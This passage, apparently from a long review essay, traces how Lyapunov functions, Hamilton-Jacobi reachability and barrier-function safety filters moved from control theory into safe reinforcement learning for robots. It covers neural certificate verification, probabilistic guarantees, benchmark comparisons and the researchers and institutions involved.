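Results from outside Berkeley and its alumni are also good, but the safety claims weaken as tasks become higher-dimensional. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports no constraint violations on low-dimensional tasks. On high-dimensional tasks, it claims only fewer violations than existing methods, along with higher reward. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the discounted recursion to road vehicles and proves that its version is also a contraction.

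### Several objectives in one value

Oswin So and Chuchu Fan combined safety with stability in 2023. They wanted a simulated F-16, modeled with 17 state variables, to settle inside a low corridor above the ground without hitting it. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be a cost that is zero once the aircraft has settled. Under suitable assumptions, the total future cost is a Lyapunov function. So and Fan add a variable z to the state, a cost allowance that falls by c(x) at every step, and learn a value that shows whether some policy stays safe and keeps the total cost within z. The smallest z for which such a policy exists gives the best safe policy.

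Reachability theory had five usual tasks, each with its own value function. They include avoiding a region until a deadline, reaching a target by a deadline, and being in a given place exactly at the deadline. None of the five covers all the others. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) looked for a single task that covers them all.

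Their generalised task allows two ways to succeed. Imagine a delivery drone that must either drop its parcel by noon or be back on its pad at noon, and must stay clear of buildings until it has done one or the other. Its score is

the larger of max_s min{ g(x_s), smallest ℓ up to s } and min{ e(x_T), smallest ℓ up to T }

where T is noon, s is any time up to noon, g is the margin for delivery and e the margin for being on the pad. If g is minus infinity and e is very large, only the safety margins remain, and the score is that of the pure safety problem. Other choices give the other four tasks.

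Only the differential equation's condition at time T changes. Hirsch and colleagues use this to chain tasks, and they prove that the result is exact as long as the dynamics are known. For example, if different airspace rules apply after noon, one first solves the afternoon problem and then uses its value at noon as e in the morning problem. Other recent work similarly uses these basic pieces to break down tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C".

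### The sizes reached

Ganai and colleagues list the largest problem on which each group published results. The table adds DeepReach and the systems involved.

| Work | Task | Most state variables | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akametalu and colleagues (2018) | Avoid failure, model known | 3 | Worst case |
| Fisac and colleagues (2019) | Avoid failure | 18 (half-cheetah) | None |
| Hsu and colleagues (2021) | Reach a goal and avoid failure | 6 (lunar lander) | None |
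| DeepReach (2021) | Avoid failure, model known | 10 (two cars) | Possible |
| Yu and colleagues (2022) | Reward without violations | 112 (lidar) | None |
| Ganai and colleagues (2023) | Reward with the least probability of violation | 76 (lidar) | Random |
| ISAACS (2023) | Avoid failure | 5 (race car) | Worst case and random |
| So and Fan (2023) | Settle and avoid failure | 17 (F-16) | None |

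The problems with the most variables leave out the worst-case disturbance, the part of reachability analysis that had kept the quadrotor from hitting the floor. Their variable counts also overstate the difficulty somewhat, because neighbouring lidar beams mostly hit the same object and a robot with a hundred beams may still have only a few ways to move. The methods that include a worst-case opponent have handled only three and five variables, or ten if one counts DeepReach. Most of the larger systems have too many variables to solve on a grid, so the learned V can only be checked in simulation.

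## Does the guarantee survive when the certificate is a neural network?

The theorems about Lyapunov functions and safety values assume a function that meets its condition at every state. A trained neural network only approximately meets the condition, at most of the states in its training data. For a safety filter, how much this matters depends on where the errors are.

Suppose the car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, with V = 1 at 41 m and V = −1 at 39 m. At 41 m, the learner proposes holding its speed for a tenth of a second, which would bring the car to 39 m. A filter with the exact V rejects this and brakes at once. But if a network has learned V to within 2 m everywhere and outputs +1 at 39 m, the filter permits the action, and the crash can no longer be prevented. The same error at 200 m from the wall would not change the filter's decision. The average error reported in training doesn't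 show where the errors occur. A learner rewarded for driving fast also keeps returning to the boundary where V = 0, so it is likely to reach states where the network is wrong.

Researchers have responded either by checking the finished network or by building the filter so that the network's errors cost freedom instead of safety.

### Searching for a counterexample

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, pair a learner with a program that tries to refute it. The learner adjusts a controller and a network L together, starting the controller from a standard linear design. It minimises the average, over sampled states, of

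max(0, −L(x)) + max(0, dL/dt) + L(0)²

Each term is positive only where L breaks one of the Lyapunov conditions.

When the average is close to zero, the second program, a constraint solver called dReal, searches the whole region for a state where L ≤ 0 or dL/dt ≥ 0. Any state it finds joins the training data, and the learner starts again. The solver may report a violation where the conditions narrowly hold, which adds an unnecessary training example. But if it reports that no violation exists, there is none, and the procedure stops with a proof.

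The method certified regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of the linear design. In total, the solver took 0.6 units of time for a pendulum with two state variables, 51 for a hovering aircraft with six, and 458 for a two-joint arm with four. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is presumably seconds.

Two concessions weaken these proofs. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the aircraft and the arm after training because the solver ran into numerical trouble. The solver also skips a small ball around the target, where L is so close to zero that rounding errors matter. The researchers regard disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. But the ball contains all states with |x|² below ε, and their reported ε of 0.04 for the pendulum gives it a radius of 0.2. A motionless pendulum leaning by 11 degrees lies inside it, so the proof does not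 show that the pendulum ever stands upright.

Some later papers close this hole with a separate argument near the target, based on the system's linear approximation there. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it. Its list of test problems marks several earlier dReal results as proving only an "ε-ROA", a region of attraction with a ball around the target left out. *LLM2Cert* aims to prove the full region for the same systems.

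*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used mixed-integer programming, which splits a piecewise-linear network into its linear cases and collects a list of counterexamples as it runs. This method scales better than dReal as state variables are added, but the system's equations must also be piecewise linear, so a designer has to approximate them first.

### Checking whole boxes of states

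Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The verifier they describe, α,β-CROWN, calculates a lower bound on an expression over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the condition holds at every state in the box. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the program splits the box in two and tries both halves.

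Tighter bounds require fewer cuts. In the earlier example, the next state is 1.5x − 1 for x between 1 and 2, and L = |x|. L falls everywhere from 1 to 1.9 if the drop, x − (1.5x − 1), is positive there. A crude method bounds the two terms separately. Since x is at least 1 and 1.5x − 1 is at most 1.85, it can conclude only that the drop is at least −0.85, which doesn't show that L falls. It must split the interval into six boxes, the narrowest about 0.05 wide, before every bound is positive. α,β-CROWN keeps track of how both terms depend on x, so it simplifies the drop to 1 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.05 on the whole interval, and needs only one box.

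This bookkeeping is exact for linear operations. Where the network or the physics is curved, the program encloses the curve between two straight lines, and the gap between them shrinks as the box does. Cutting each variable of a six-variable system into six slices would give 46,656 boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, applied this verifier to neural controllers and changed the condition it checks. Earlier methods required L to fall throughout a chosen box and then certified the largest level set of L that fitted inside, which leaves much of the box uncertified. Suppose a controller shrinks a two-dimensional state by a tenth at every step, and L is the squared distance from the target. Every state in the square from −1 to 1 is safe, but the largest level set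 inside it is a disc with 79 per cent of the area. In six dimensions, the ball fills only 8 per cent of the box.

Yang and colleagues instead impose conditions only on states in the box where L is below a threshold ρ. From each of these states, L must fall by a fixed fraction and the next state must still be in the box. The other states need no proof because nobody claims they are safe. The change mattered most for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Under the old condition, a quick search always found violations during training, so no candidate was ever worth verifying.

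They trained with this quick search, which follows the gradient towards the worst violation, and ran the slower verifier only afterwards. Verification could still take hours. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to training that removes violations at single points, while verification requires tight bounds over boxes. They train on the bounds themselves and split the boxes where the bounds are still inconclusive. The verifier can then start from these boxes instead of from scratch.

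| Work | System | Variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | 49 s |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.8 h |

Shi and colleagues also certified larger regions, by a factor of 16 for the quadrotor whose state is known and 164 for the one with lidar. In the lidar version, four of the eight variables describe the error in the controller's estimate of the quadrotor's state.

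Most of the gain since 2024 has been in speed. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a network built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, is linear within each of a finite number of regions. A linear function on such a region is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to determine whether L is positive. The slope of L is constant inside a region, so only the system's equations still need to be bounded there. In the paper's example, a network with eight units divides a two-variable state space into 16 regions, and the check finds violations in ten of them, which go back into training. That system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, which is a good reason to use a network.

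Yarbrough and colleagues report that they list the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that verifying Lyapunov functions of this kind is co-NP-complete. A bad state is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly rule out bad states in every case. Faster programs can therefore verify larger problems, but some will remain out of reach. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports larger verified regions than existing techniques but leaves high-dimensional systems to future work. The learned safety values in the previous section covered far larger systems, but without any proof.

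A completed verification can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind a 2023 result by Wu and colleagues had skipped parts of the box for a planar aircraft with six variables. When they corrected the code, the method failed on that aircraft. They also mention errors and reproducibility problems in Chang's results for systems with more than two variables.

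### Repairing a barrier function

Hand-made certificates have the same weakness as learned ones. Many drivers keep a two-second distance, which corresponds to the barrier function h = p − 2v. For the braking car, this rule requires 20 m at 10 m/s, twice the stopping distance. At 30 m/s it requires only 60 m, although stopping takes 90 m, and a car that starts to brake at 60 m hits the wall at 17 m/s. The barrier condition fails at that state, where h is zero and changes by −30 + 2·5 = −20 per second even under full braking, so no control can keep the car in the supposedly safe set.

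Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, repair a candidate barrier function by starting a grid computation from it instead of from the safety margin ℓ. They prove that each round leaves the function at least as safe as before, and that the rounds converge to a valid barrier function. A robot can therefore use the intermediate versions while the computation continues. The candidate can come from an engineer's rule of thumb or a neural network. The grid limits the method to systems with at most about six variables.

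### Testing a reachable set with random states

For larger systems, Albert Lin and Somil Bansal accepted a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. Their 2023 paper *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* starts from a value function learned by DeepReach, the network that solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation directly. They draw random states, simulate the learned safety policy from each one, and record which runs fail. The highest learned value among the failed states becomes a correction δ, and only states with a learned value above δ count as safe. If the highest learned value among states that led to a car crash is 1.7, the filter brakes when the value reaches 1.7 instead of 0.

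To derive the probability, one ranks the states from which the policy fails by their learned value and takes the top group that makes up a thousandth of all states. The correction δ can end up below this whole group only if every random draw missed it. With N draws, the chance of that is 0.999^N, which for 14,000 draws is less than one in a million. So with near certainty, at most one state in a thousand is both above δ and unsafe. The method's main attraction is that the required number of simulations doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Lin and Bansal applied it to collision avoidance among several vehicles and to a rocket landing.

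One outlying failure at a high value can raise δ and exclude most of the safe set. Their second paper, in 2024, therefore lets the designer tolerate a few failures above the threshold in exchange for a weaker probabilistic guarantee. *SCORE* (2026) pursues a statistical certificate for regions of attraction using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima.

The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to states drawn at random, but a vehicle does not visit states that way. If the remaining bad states lie close to the boundary and a reward-seeking learner spends its time there, it may encounter them far more often than once in a thousand. The simulations must also include the worst disturbance the designer wants to cover, or the probability applies only to milder ones.

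### Simulating the fallback before each action

The last approach assumes the network is wrong somewhere and never relies on the value it outputs. Like the supervisor in the reach-avoid work of Hsu and colleagues, the filter simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the path ends safely, for instance with a stopped car. Otherwise, the filter continues the fallback plan it approved one step earlier, so if the first plan is safe, a safe plan exists at every later step.

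For the car at 41 m, the simulated path ends in the wall, so the filter rejects the action regardless of the network's value. If the fallback is itself a badly trained network that brakes at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 m. The poor network therefore makes the filter intervene about 10 m earlier than necessary, but it doesn't make the car crash.

ISAACS makes this check for every allowed disturbance. As Ganai and colleagues describe it, the filter approximates the dynamics as linear around the simulated path, adds a simple feedback rule that pulls the vehicle back towards that path, and checks H steps ahead. If the check fails, the vehicle follows the path approved earlier. If that path runs out, the learned safety policy takes over without a check.

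The proof therefore covers H steps. At ten decisions a second, a car needs 40 steps to stop from 20 m/s, so with a shorter horizon the filter would approve plans that end with the car still moving. The filter also has to repeat the computation at every decision, and its model has to be accurate enough. Tonkens and Herbert review related filters that simulate a fixed backup policy, and note that those that need less computation can perform poorly near the edge of the safe set and have to be tuned by hand to balance safety against performance.

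### Do the control-derived learners win on shared tests?

The people who invented Lyapunov and reachability learners produced most of the evidence that these methods beat Lagrangian ones. Examples include Chow's experiments and the 2022 paper by Yu and colleagues on reachability-constrained learning. The 2022 paper used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots pursue goals on a floor with hazards, and reported better constraint satisfaction than methods with a cost budget.

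Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym in 2019 with a comparison of ordinary learners, their Lagrangian versions, and constrained policy optimization, a close relative of these methods. The Lagrangian learners kept to the cost limit more reliably than constrained policy optimization, which exceeded it on nearly all the tasks. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors. Achiam had invented constrained policy optimization, so he had no motive to make it look bad. Chow and colleagues had shown that their first Lyapunov variant is nearly equivalent to it, so the result is also evidence against that variant, though Ray and colleagues did not test it. The Safety Gym experiments do not bear on the variant that corrects each action.

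The scoring also matters, because Safety Gym adds up the cost of every step in an episode and compares the total with a limit, by default 25 in 1,000 steps. A Lagrangian learner controls exactly this total, whereas a reachability learner minimises the worst single violation. After a violation of size 2, further violations of size 1 add nothing to the reachability learner's objective, which therefore gives it no incentive to leave the hazard. Ganai and colleagues list this as a limitation of the reachability value, which by itself does not lead a system back to safety. For systems with random transitions, they therefore combined the probability of a violation with the cumulative cost. However, a policy that enters a hazard 20 times per episode passes the benchmark, although it is unsafe by the standards of reachability theory.

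Newer suites haven't settled the question. Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in 2023 as a successor, came with a library of mostly Lagrangian and other budget-based learners. By contrast, the 2022 suite safe-control-gym, from Angela Schoellig's group, supplies equations of motion for its cart-pole and quadrotor tasks so that barrier-function filters and predictive controllers can compete with ordinary reinforcement learning. These filters have an advantage over Lagrangian learners because they are given a model. A fair comparison would give both sides the same knowledge and report rare failures as well as average cost. Present evidence better supports the claim that control-derived methods have fewer violations on small systems with known equations than the claim that they are better in general.

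### What "guarantee" means in each case

A solver or verifier proves results only about the equations it is given. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for a planar quadrotor whose dynamics are represented by a small ReLU network, trained to imitate the real equations. This keeps the problem simple enough for more verifiers to enter, but the resulting proof applies to this approximation rather than to the real equations.

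To apply a proof to a real machine, the designer has to bound the model's error. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, do this for learned dynamics. They train several networks on the same data, use the average as the model, and take a multiple of the spread between the networks as the largest possible error. They then compute a safe set by treating this error as the opponent in a reachability game, and prove that the set is safe if the real error stays within the assumed range at every state. They call their measure of the error heuristic. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, especially where there are no data. The method worked in simulation on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the real error stays within the assumed range.

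Lin and Bansal's guarantee is a probability over sampled states, and it too is affected by the simulator's errors. An empirical rate gives a weaker assurance. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for instance, replaces the solver in its first training stage with a gradient search and ends that stage when fewer than 1 per cent of the counterexample samples still violate the Lyapunov condition. That is a sensible stopping rule, but the Lyapunov argument can fail if even one state along the path violates the condition.

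Benchmark scores are empirical rates as well. If a policy completes 1,000 independent test runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. This bound applies only to runs that resemble the tests.

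## Why did these borrowings from control theory succeed?

Perkins and Barto published their Lyapunov paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2002. Its theorems were correct and its citations clear, but few people built on it for more than a decade. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey from the University of Toronto, describes a steep rise in such work over the previous five years, by both control and reinforcement learning researchers. A good explanation of why these borrowings succeeded also has to account for why so few people built on the 2002 paper at first.

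There are five plausible explanations: the two fields share their mathematics, the researchers who borrowed the methods had trained in both, some of the methods work with any learning algorithm, anyone can see that a robot crash is a failure, and institutions funded and published the work. Factors already present in 2002 cannot explain the change on their own. The comparison can rule out explanations but can't prove one, because many things changed together between 2002 and 2017 and there are only a handful of cases.

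### The equations were already related

Both fields use dynamic programming. Take Bellman's recursion without a discount, let each step last a short time Δt, and let r be the reward per second and f the rate at which the state changes:

J(x) = max_u [ r(x, u)·Δt + J(x + f(x, u)·Δt) ]

Over a short step, J changes by about ∂J/∂x · f · Δt. Substituting this, cancelling J(x) on both sides and dividing by Δt leaves

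0 = max_u [ r(x, u) + ∂J/∂x · f(x, u) ]

which is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The same steps work for the safety value. While the worst moment still lies ahead, V(x) = max_u V(x + f·Δt), which turns into 0 = max_u [ ∂V/∂x · f ]. This is the equation behind the quadrotor's safe set, without the disturbance. Only the reward is missing.

The relation clearly helped Akametalu in his 2018 Berkeley thesis, *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*. In one chapter he updates a safe set with temporal-difference learning. In the next he examines contraction, first for reachability and then for discounted sums of rewards, and goes on to the discounted minimum that made reachability learnable.

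But both theories date from the 1950s, so their shared mathematics can't explain the timing. The first flights didn't depend on it either, because the quadrotor's filter treats the learner as a black box and would protect one that had no value function. The shared mathematics does explain how control theorists could move reachability inside reinforcement learning in 2018 and 2019, after the filter had already worked.

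### Advisers on both sides

Akametalu's thesis committee consisted of the control theorist Claire Tomlin, the reinforcement learning researcher Pieter Abbeel and the mathematician Lawrence Evans. In his acknowledgements, Akametalu credits their expertise in optimal control, reinforcement learning and partial differential equations, all of which the thesis needed.

Jaime Fisac shared first authorship of the 2017 quadrotor paper with him. In the podcast interview *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac*, Nash (2019) introduces Fisac as an electrical engineer from Madrid with a master's degree in aeronautics from Cranfield. At Berkeley he worked with Tomlin, her fellow control theorist Shankar Sastry, and Anca Dragan, who studies how robots interact with people. He then became a research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo. According to his faculty page, *Jaime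 Fernández Fisac*, he now directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton and in 2023 co-founded a company that develops delivery robots.

Jeremy Gillula wrote the group's first thesis on the subject. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford, but Tomlin was his main adviser. A speaker biography in Stanford Law School's *SAILS Symposium* describes the thesis as "fusing control theoretic and machine learning techniques".

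The Lyapunov work of 2017 came from a similar arrangement. According to the thesis list of Schoellig's Dynamic Systems Lab, she and Andreas Krause, a machine-learning researcher in Zurich, jointly advised Felix Berkenkamp's 2019 doctorate on safe exploration. Schoellig has a master's degree in engineering cybernetics, according to *Prof. Dr. Angela P. Schoellig* from TUM, her present university in Munich. Bosch's *Our People* lists Berkenkamp as a research scientist still working on safe exploration. His co-author Matteo Turchetta was hosted mainly by Krause and spent time with Sebastian Trimpe in Aachen. Turchetta's *Safety and robustness in reinforcement learning* describes his research as combining ideas from control theory and machine learning.

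Younger researchers have trained the same way. Dragan and Tomlin co-chaired the committee for Bajcsy's 2022 thesis. At Caltech, Cheng wrote *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (2021), a mechanical engineering thesis, for a committee that included Aaron Ames, known for his work on control barrier functions, and Yisong Yue, a machine-learning researcher.

This pattern comes from looking only at people whose work succeeded. A proper test would also count the students with advisers on both sides whose theses led nowhere, and it would require information about everyone's training. The 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues, for example, lists its authors' affiliations (DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook AI Research) but not what they had studied.

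Perkins got the theorems right without formal training in both fields, so a sound borrowing does not require it. According to Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Theodore Perkins*, all three of his degrees are in computer science, and his adviser, Andrew Barto, co-founded reinforcement learning. Sascha Engelbrecht, a postdoc in Barto's laboratory, had started the line of research.

After his doctorate, Perkins changed fields. He became a postdoc at McGill under Leon Glass and Michael Hallett, and later an assistant professor there. In *Theodore J. Perkins / Perkins Lab*, he describes his subject as the dynamics of biochemical networks. In January 2009 he moved to Ottawa, where he works on gene regulation and regenerative medicine. He still studies feedback to some extent, as in a 2025 paper on identifying negative feedback loops in genetic networks.

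Gillula also left. He told Caltech's *My Own Devices* that halfway through his doctorate he noticed he was lying awake over what companies did with people's data, not over whether his robot would crash. He spent six years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and then became a privacy engineer at Google. In his case the research continued without him. Akametalu thanks a "Safe Learning Team" of Fisac, Melanie Zeilinger, Shahab Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin for his first paper, and Tomlin was still supervising theses in the area nine years after Gillula's.

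Barto had co-written a paper in 1994 in which a learner steered a robot by mixing the gradients of two Lyapunov functions, so by 2002 his interest in the idea had lasted at least eight years. Perkins and Barto therefore do not seem to have lacked a group that could outlast one student. A permanent professor who cares about the subject may be necessary for a borrowing to succeed, but in their case it was not enough.

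### A filter that accepts any learner

A method that works with any learner is easier to adopt than one that requires a new learning algorithm, and the Berkeley group made this modularity one of its three criteria. But Perkins and Barto's method was also modular, since it treats the learner as a black box.

Someone who already has a program that outputs motor torques would have to rebuild it around the 2002 method's menu of controllers. Fisac and colleagues' filter, by contrast, accepts the learner's thrust command directly, so they could choose a published policy gradient algorithm for its ease of implementation.

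Computing the filter's safe set is still demanding, but modularity lets specialists divide the work. A safety specialist can recompute the safe set without changing the learner, and a learning specialist can replace the learner without understanding differential games.

A method doesn't have to be modular to succeed, either. Chow and colleagues' 2018 method changes how the learner improves its policy, and Jeddi and colleagues still built on it. In 2019, Chow and colleagues moved towards the modular form. They recommended the version that corrects each action, partly because it fits naturally into an existing training pipeline.

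### Crashes

Perkins and Barto list backgammon, job-shop scheduling, elevator dispatching and option pricing as the successes of reinforcement learning by 2002. They remark that safety was either no concern in these applications or easy to achieve. Playing backgammon badly, for example, caused no damage.

Failures had little consequence in the simulator. Some of the learners without Lyapunov knowledge tended to drive the pendulum round faster and faster, so Perkins and Barto restricted its speed to between −6 and 6 radians per second, which takes a line of code. On a real machine, the same learner might have destroyed the motor. That risk is one reason for wanting a guarantee, but their readers saw no such damage.

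Safety became a requirement for learning, because a broken quadrotor collects no data. Gillula explains in a thesis abstract that researchers rarely run reinforcement learning on real hardware because bad training data could make the robot do something catastrophic. Fisac and colleagues add that a collision can end the learning process. In the slide talk *Provably Correct Learning*, Akametalu (2017) asked whether a quadrotor can learn to fly from scratch, and answered that it can in the long run, "but must avoid crashing first".

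The first figure of the 2017 paper shows two photographs of a quadrotor near a fan, one with the online check and one without it, and links to a video. Readers can see which is better without understanding the theorem. A crash is also easy to express mathematically, because the quadrotor's height is already a safety margin that falls below 0 m in a crash.

Perkins and Barto conceded in 2002 that training only in simulation would avoid crashes during learning. By 2017, Fisac and colleagues could answer that neural-network policies had proved vulnerable to small differences between training and use, and that a real robot always differs a little from its simulator.

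Two things limit this explanation. Chow and colleagues tested their 2018 method on a grid where the agent bumps into obstacles and carries on, so the idea entered machine-learning laboratories without any dramatic failure. The evidence also comes mostly from talks and the introductions of papers, where researchers say why their work matters, so it shows what they thought would persuade people, not necessarily what did.

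### 2002 and 2017 compared

| | Perkins and Barto | Fisac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Funders named | Two National Science Foundation grants | Two National Science Foundation projects, three Navy programmes, one Air Force programme, and support for individual authors |
| Published in | A machine-learning journal | A control journal |
| Tested on | Simulated pendulum and robot arm | Two types of real quadrotor |
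| State variables | 2 and 6 | 2 |
| What the learner adjusts | For the arm, roughly 1.6 million weights | The weights of a linear thrust formula |

The work had funding in both years, from more programmes in 2017. The two National Science Foundation projects belonged to its programme on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical processes. The four military grants came from a scheme that supports teams from several disciplines, which suits a combination of control theory and machine learning. One of the two civilian projects, called FORCES, also held the meeting where Akametalu gave his talk, so it provided an audience too. The acknowledgements identify the funders, but they don't establish whether the work would have happened without them, and many programmes with the same funders produce no work that is remembered.

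There were also places to publish in 2002. Perkins and Barto had presented their work at two large artificial intelligence conferences the year before, and in 2002 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*. Its proceedings contain ten papers, including theirs, one on a driver's assistant in cars, one on safe learning in monkeys and one entitled "User-Agent Value Alignment". Judging by the titles, the participants shared a concern but not a method. All of these venues belonged to artificial intelligence, so a control theorist had little reason to come across the work.

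Tomlin's group presented its work to control theorists at the Conference on Decision and Control in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues published the full paper in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2019. Berkenkamp instead presented the 2017 Lyapunov method at a machine-learning conference. The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, which brings the two audiences together, began in 2019, too late to have caused the papers from 2017 and 2018, and is more likely one of their results. It may well have helped since then. ML Anthology's *Schoellig, Angela P*, a list of her machine-learning publications, includes a 2022 paper from that conference on learning barrier conditions online.

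Computing power explains less of this success than it seems to. The learner in the 2002 arm experiments stored 312,500 weights for each of five actions, using 20 overlapping grids per action with five divisions in each of six dimensions (20 × 5⁶). Each experiment ran 450,000 trials. The 2017 learner was far smaller, and its safety analysis had only two state variables, which solvers could already handle in 2005.

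Perkins and Barto cite grid methods that could handle four or, with difficulty, five state variables, and in 2018 Akametalu still put the practical limit at about six.

Deep learning did make a difference. It created demand for filters because learners became capable enough to be worth putting on robots but were too opaque to trust. Fisac and colleagues open with both points, citing successes in arcade games and physics simulators, although their own quadrotor used no neural network. Deep learning also removed the need for grids in the learner. With the 2002 scheme, the half-cheetah's 18 state variables would have needed 20 × 5¹⁸ weights, about 76 trillion, per action. The later methods that learn V or L with a network could not have worked on problems of this size in 2002.

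Later authors criticise the 2002 paper's method rather than blaming computers, money or journals for its slow uptake. Berkenkamp and Fisac, for example, objected to its ready-made policies and its restrictions on the learner. These objections suggest that the delay came from the method itself, which required the most knowledge where learning was least necessary, and that uptake had to wait until the 2010s, when somebody built a version that started from a rough model and a bound on its error.

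Of the changes between the two dates, real robots and better learners fit the timing best, followed by this reduction in what the designer has to know. All three appeared within a few years of each other in overlapping groups, so the evidence is correlational and can't show how much each contributed.

### Exporters and importers

Control theorists themselves brought some of these methods to robot learning. Tomlin, for example, is a control theorist whose group brought over a tool of its own, reachable sets. In the abstract of a talk at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reproduced in Robohub's *Claire J. Tomlin* (2018), she starts from the needs of robot learning, offers reachable sets as the answer, reviews their use in air traffic management, and then presents a toolbox that combines them with data. In the other direction, Fisac (2025) tells control researchers in *Games and Filters*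 that reinforcement learning can build safety filters for problems that model-based methods cannot handle, such as walking robots and city driving.

Other borrowings were made by people whose main field was learning. Barto's laboratory is the clearest case. Another is Kretchmar's *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000), a computer science thesis from Colorado State University that starts from the conflict between aggressive control and stability. Perkins and Barto thought its method worked well in simulation on realistic problems but allowed only limited kinds of learner and system. Chow and colleagues brought Lyapunov functions into three industrial laboratories. Berkenkamp and Turchetta fit neither description, because each had advisers from both control and learning.

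Who brought these tools into reinforcement learning matters for the charge that artificial intelligence researchers blindly reinvent what older fields already know. Control theorists who brought their own methods across were not reinventing them, but their work doesn't show that reinforcement learning researchers looked for those methods. Only the cases where reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the tools themselves are evidence that they did.

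The researchers who brought these methods into learning knew the earlier work. Perkins and Barto, for example, point out that Kalman and Bertram had noted by 1960 that a system can descend the same Lyapunov function in several ways, and that a designer can use this freedom to optimise something else. They claim as new mainly the application to learning systems.

In their conclusion, they write that in reinforcement learning "it is a mistake to ignore" the tools of control theorists, engineers and roboticists. They would hardly have needed to warn of this if everyone around them was already using those tools, so their colleagues were not necessarily as careful as they were.

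## Who took up the methods, and who did not?

Roboticists followed the advice that Perkins and Barto gave in 2002, and part of the reinforcement learning field eventually did too. The alignment research agendas of 2015 to 2017 pointed to control theory, and one recommended reachability analysis by name, but none tested it. The main text of the next large agenda, in 2021, didn't mention it.

### Robotics and safe reinforcement learning

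Ganai and colleagues list fourteen papers as the main works on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in learned control. Members of Tomlin's group led six of the seven papers from 2014 to 2019. Of the seven from 2021 to 2023, Fisac's laboratory produced three, and Bingqing Chen, Dongjie Yu, Oswin So and Ganai led the other four. Counting first authors gives only a rough measure of how far the method spread beyond its inventors, because Ganai and colleagues chose the papers and included their own work. Their co-author Sylvia Herbert also studied under Tomlin, so at least one of the newer groups has ties to Berkeley.

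Boris Ivanovic, the one early outsider, used reachability in 2019 to choose where a learner should start practising, rather than for safety. A learner that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time without finding it. Ivanovic and his co-authors therefore used a simplified model to compute the states from which the goal could be reached in a short time, trained the learner from those, and then enlarged the set step by step. A car learning to park would start a metre from the space, then gradually farther away, until it was starting from the street. The model could be crude because they used it only to choose the starting points, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the learner.

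Review articles are another sign of uptake. Besides the Toronto survey of 2021, Ganai and colleagues list four earlier reviews of neighbouring topics. Bansal's covers reachability for larger systems. Chen and Tomlin's covers ways to split a system into smaller ones and their use in managing drone traffic. Althoff's group reviews methods that push a set of states forward through the dynamics and guarantee that the result is an overestimate. Dawson's group reviews neural Lyapunov and barrier functions. None of the four covers the growing work on safety values learned together with a policy, so Ganai and colleagues wrote their review to fill that gap.

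The inputs have also grown. The networks in a 2022 paper from Fisac's laboratory take in four colour images of 90 by 160 pixels at a time, plus a dozen other numbers. That makes about 173,000 inputs, too many dimensions for any grid to cover.

Ganai and colleagues also report uses of Hamilton–Jacobi equations in yeast metabolism, tumour growth under chemotherapy, fusion reactors and a small power grid in Chile. Most of these uses provide little evidence of how the safety methods spread, because the equations come from optimal control and are decades older than safe learning. A grid operator who uses them to manage energy has drawn on optimal control, as Tomlin did, rather than on Tomlin's work.

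### Machines in service

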